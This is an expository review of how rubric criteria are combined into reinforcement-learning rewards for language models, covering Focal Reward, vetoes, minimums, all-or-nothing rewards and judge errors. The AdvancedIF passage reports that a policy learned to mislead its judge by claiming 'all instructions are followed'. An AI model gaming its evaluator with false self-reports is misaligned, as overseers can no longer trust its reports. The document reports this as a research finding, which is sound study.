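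The order had at least as much effect as the alternation. For the model with 4 billion parameters, searching for an order raised the score from 0.712 to as much as 0.746, a larger gain than replacing the sum produced. The search increased training time by about 30%.

### Weights that follow unmet criteria

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, keep all the criteria in the reward but change their weights during training. For each prompt, the method estimates how far the policy already satisfies each criterion. This estimate, $P_k$, is the average score on criterion $k$ across the sampled responses, with more influence for responses that score well overall. The new weight is proportional to

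$$w_k\,(1-P_k+\epsilon)^{\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\gamma$ is 2 in the main experiments. The method scales the weights to keep their total unchanged, then compares the responses in pairs by their weighted sums. A response gains one point for a narrow win and two for a clear one, and loses the same amounts for defeats.

Focal Reward is still a weighted sum at every step, so it moves the exchange rates without abolishing them. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the rate between criteria $j$ and $k$ is

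$$\frac{w_j}{w_k}\left(\frac{1-P_j}{1-P_k}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

A power mean also increases the penalty for each point lost on a weak criterion, but it bases that penalty on the response's own scores. Here the penalty per point depends on how the whole group performs and is the same for every response in the group.

Suppose the policy's estimates on the chest-pain question are 0.8 each for explanation, completeness and clarity, and 0.9 for tone. The next table gives the weights when the estimate for urgent advice is low and when it is high.

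| Criterion | Original weight | Urgent advice at 0.3 | Urgent advice at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent advice | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Explanation | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Completeness | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Clarity | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Tone | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

When most answers omit the advice, the advice criterion gets almost all the weight. When most include it, the criterion gets half as much weight as the explanation criterion, so an answer that still omits the advice loses less than it would under the original weights. The method protects criteria that most answers neglect, which are not always the critical ones.

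Both effects appear in the paper's own examples. In one, a user asked the model to pretend to be a particular man. A model trained on fixed weights wrote a profile of him in the third person, while the model trained with Focal Reward spoke as him. Focal Reward had raised the weight of the first-person rule from 37.5% to 78.2%. In the other example, a user wanted help with a story about a researcher who finds a cursed artifact. Focal Reward raised the weight on suggestions for developing the story from 11.1% to 72.5%. The rule that the story must contain the researcher, the artifact and the curse had an estimate of 1.00, so its weight fell almost to zero.

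Focal Reward produced a higher pass rate than fixed weights on hard criteria, meaning those that the untrained model did badly on. For Qwen3-8B on general prompts, the rate was 42.6% with Focal Reward and 35.9% with fixed weights, while the rate on easy criteria stayed near 88%. Responses were also about a quarter shorter. The pass rate on hard criteria was still below 50% in all six combinations of model and subject.

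The gain depended on changing the weights during training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.6 on four general benchmarks with Focal Reward and 46.1 with equal fixed weights. When the researchers calculated the Focal weights once and froze them, the average was 46.0.

### A veto and a minimum in the same experiment

Huang and colleagues also trained models with two strict rules. One used the rubric's hard rules as a veto, like a cut-off, and the other based the reward on the lowest criterion score, like the minimum. The fixed sums used either equal weights or weights that GPT-4o chose for each prompt, and Focal Reward started from each of these. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, four for general prompts and two for science and medicine.

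| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.82 | 49.98 | 54.42 |
| Veto | 40.19 | 53.70 | 61.38 |
| Minimum | 40.59 | 53.96 | 61.30 |
| Sum, equal weights | 43.49 | 58.01 | 65.47 |
| Sum, GPT-4o weights | 43.25 | 58.64 | 66.36 |
| Focal, from equal weights | 45.68 | 60.02 | 67.91 |
| Focal, from GPT-4o weights | 45.25 | 59.96 | 68.86 |

On all three models, Focal Reward did best, followed by the fixed sums and then the strict rules. For Qwen3-8B, a fixed sum beat the veto by more than 4 points, and Focal Reward beat the fixed sum by about half as much. These results are evidence against forbidding compensation outright in a reward.

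The veto trailed the sum with GPT-4o weights by more on some benchmarks than on others. On Qwen3-8B, two-thirds of the gap came from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two tests of general chat. On AlpacaEval, the veto scored 59.4 and the sum 71.8. On HealthBench, they scored 44.2 and 47.4.

Huang and colleagues also did not report how often the trained model breaks a hard rule, which is the result that matters most for a veto. They gave pass rates on hard criteria only for the fixed weights and Focal Reward. They described the veto and the minimum in one line each, so other versions of these rules might do better. They did not test why the two rules fell behind, although other experiments offer some clues.

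### When every response gets the same reward

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses to it get the same reward, which often happened with ProRubric's single all-or-nothing group. Strict rules make such ties more likely. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and the policy meets each one independently with the same probability. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if a response meets all ten and 0 otherwise. The table gives the chance that a response gets a reward of 1, and the chance that eight responses to a prompt all get the same reward.

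| Pass rate on each criterion | All-or-nothing reward pays | Eight equal rewards, all-or-nothing | Eight equal rewards, equally weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99% | Below 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% | 80% | Below 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% | 40% | Below 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% | Below 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 45% | 45% |

A policy that meets 70% of the criteria is doing reasonably well, but it would learn nothing from four out of five prompts. Ties are even more common in practice because real prompts differ in difficulty, and the responses to a hard prompt tend to all fail.

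*Bench2Robust* (2026), an experiment on agents that use software tools, reports such ties on 38% of training tasks, where reward did not vary without partial credit. To fix this, the researchers gave an unfinished task up to 0.3, based on the share of required actions the agent had completed. A rubric could similarly cap the reward for an answer that omits urgent advice at 0.3 and still score better failures above worse ones.

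*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compares a right-or-wrong reward with a rubric reward in training Qwen2.5-7B. Most groups of responses gave no useful signal under the right-or-wrong reward, and the rubric reward led to the best results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This supports the explanation that the right-or-wrong reward did worse because it gave too little signal, but the two rewards also measure different things, which could also account for the difference.

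A sum can also give the same reward to responses that meet different criteria, which *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls "reward ambiguity". An all-or-nothing reward avoids this for successful responses, but it gives all failures the same reward.

No aggregation rule can teach a behaviour that never appears in the samples. If all eight answers omit urgent advice, they all lose the same amount under either a veto or a larger weight. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an item contributes nothing to its model's training when every response gets the same result on it. Focal Reward may even waste weight here, because it gives the most emphasis to criteria that no response meets.

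### What one wrong verdict costs

Now suppose the judge gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, whether or not a response meets the criterion. A response that meets all ten criteria then gets the all-or-nothing reward with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. An equally weighted sum would give such responses an average reward of 0.95.

However, the strict reward less often ranks a worse response above a better one. The next table compares a perfect response with one that misses a single criterion, using the same error rate.

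| Result | All-or-nothing | Equally weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect response gets more | 58% | 70% |
| Both get the same | 41% | 23% |
| Flawed response gets more | 1% | 7% |

Under the strict reward, the judge's errors mostly produce tied scores, so they slow learning more than they push it in the wrong direction. A veto on one essential criterion wrongly rejects a good answer less often, only 5% of the time, but each wrong rejection removes the answer's entire score.

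Designers can soften this effect. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a score below 0.5 on an essential criterion triggers the veto. One partial miss, a score between 0.5 and 1, does not, but two do. Tian and colleagues use a veto only for confirmed "pitfalls", such as common hallucinations, and give partial credit for everything else.

Lv and colleagues come closest to testing this explanation. They compared hard gating with GEAR, a softer rule that used the same dependencies, and GEAR did better on every benchmark. They attribute the difference to noisy verdicts, but they did not vary the judge's error rate while keeping everything else the same, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from judge errors.

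### An all-or-nothing reward that worked

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order when they trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The model scored 51.4 before training, 58.1 after training with an all-or-nothing reward, 53.6 with the fraction of criteria met, and 55.7 with the average of the two. Their judge was far from perfect, with an agreement score (F1) of 0.728 against human verdicts. A strict reward can therefore work even when it is sparse and the judge makes errors.

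It probably helped that the untrained model already met every criterion on about half of the benchmark's prompts. If it had a 51% chance of doing so on each training prompt, eight responses to a prompt would all get the same reward less than 1% of the time. He and colleagues also added two criteria to every rubric, each of which works as a veto under an all-or-nothing reward. They require a complete answer and no self-praise, because the policy had learned to mislead the judge with claims such as "all instructions are followed".

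The benchmark also used the same rule as the strict reward, counting a response as a success only if it met every criterion. He and colleagues suggest this match and noise in the separate verdicts as reasons for the result, but they tested neither. The result shows that a strict reward can improve a strict measure, but not that the responses would also score higher on a broad measure of quality.

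### What an average can hide

The benchmarks in the Focal Reward experiment mostly reward broad quality, so they may not show the benefit of a veto. Suppose a model omits critical advice in 2 of every 100 answers, and training with a veto reduces this to 1. If the benchmark deducts 20 points for the omission, the average score rises by only 0.2 points. This gain is too small to offset a loss of 4 or 5 points on general chat, even if the omission is the failure the designer cares about most.

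*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark for professional work, scores an answer as zero if it fails any mandatory criterion. Otherwise the score is

$$0.40+0.35\,\bar g+0.25\,\bar i,$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar i$ are the pass rates on "good-to-have" and "ideal" criteria. A polished contract review that misses the liability clause gets nothing. Such a rule is easier to use in a test than in training, because a test does not need differences between failed answers to learn from.

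Even with this kind of score, a rare failure would barely change the average. If an answer loses all of its 60 points for the omission, halving the omission rate from 2% to 1% raises the average by 0.6 points. A designer who wants to know whether a veto works therefore has to count critical failures separately, on enough prompts where they could occur. None of the comparisons between sums and strict rules described here reports such a count.
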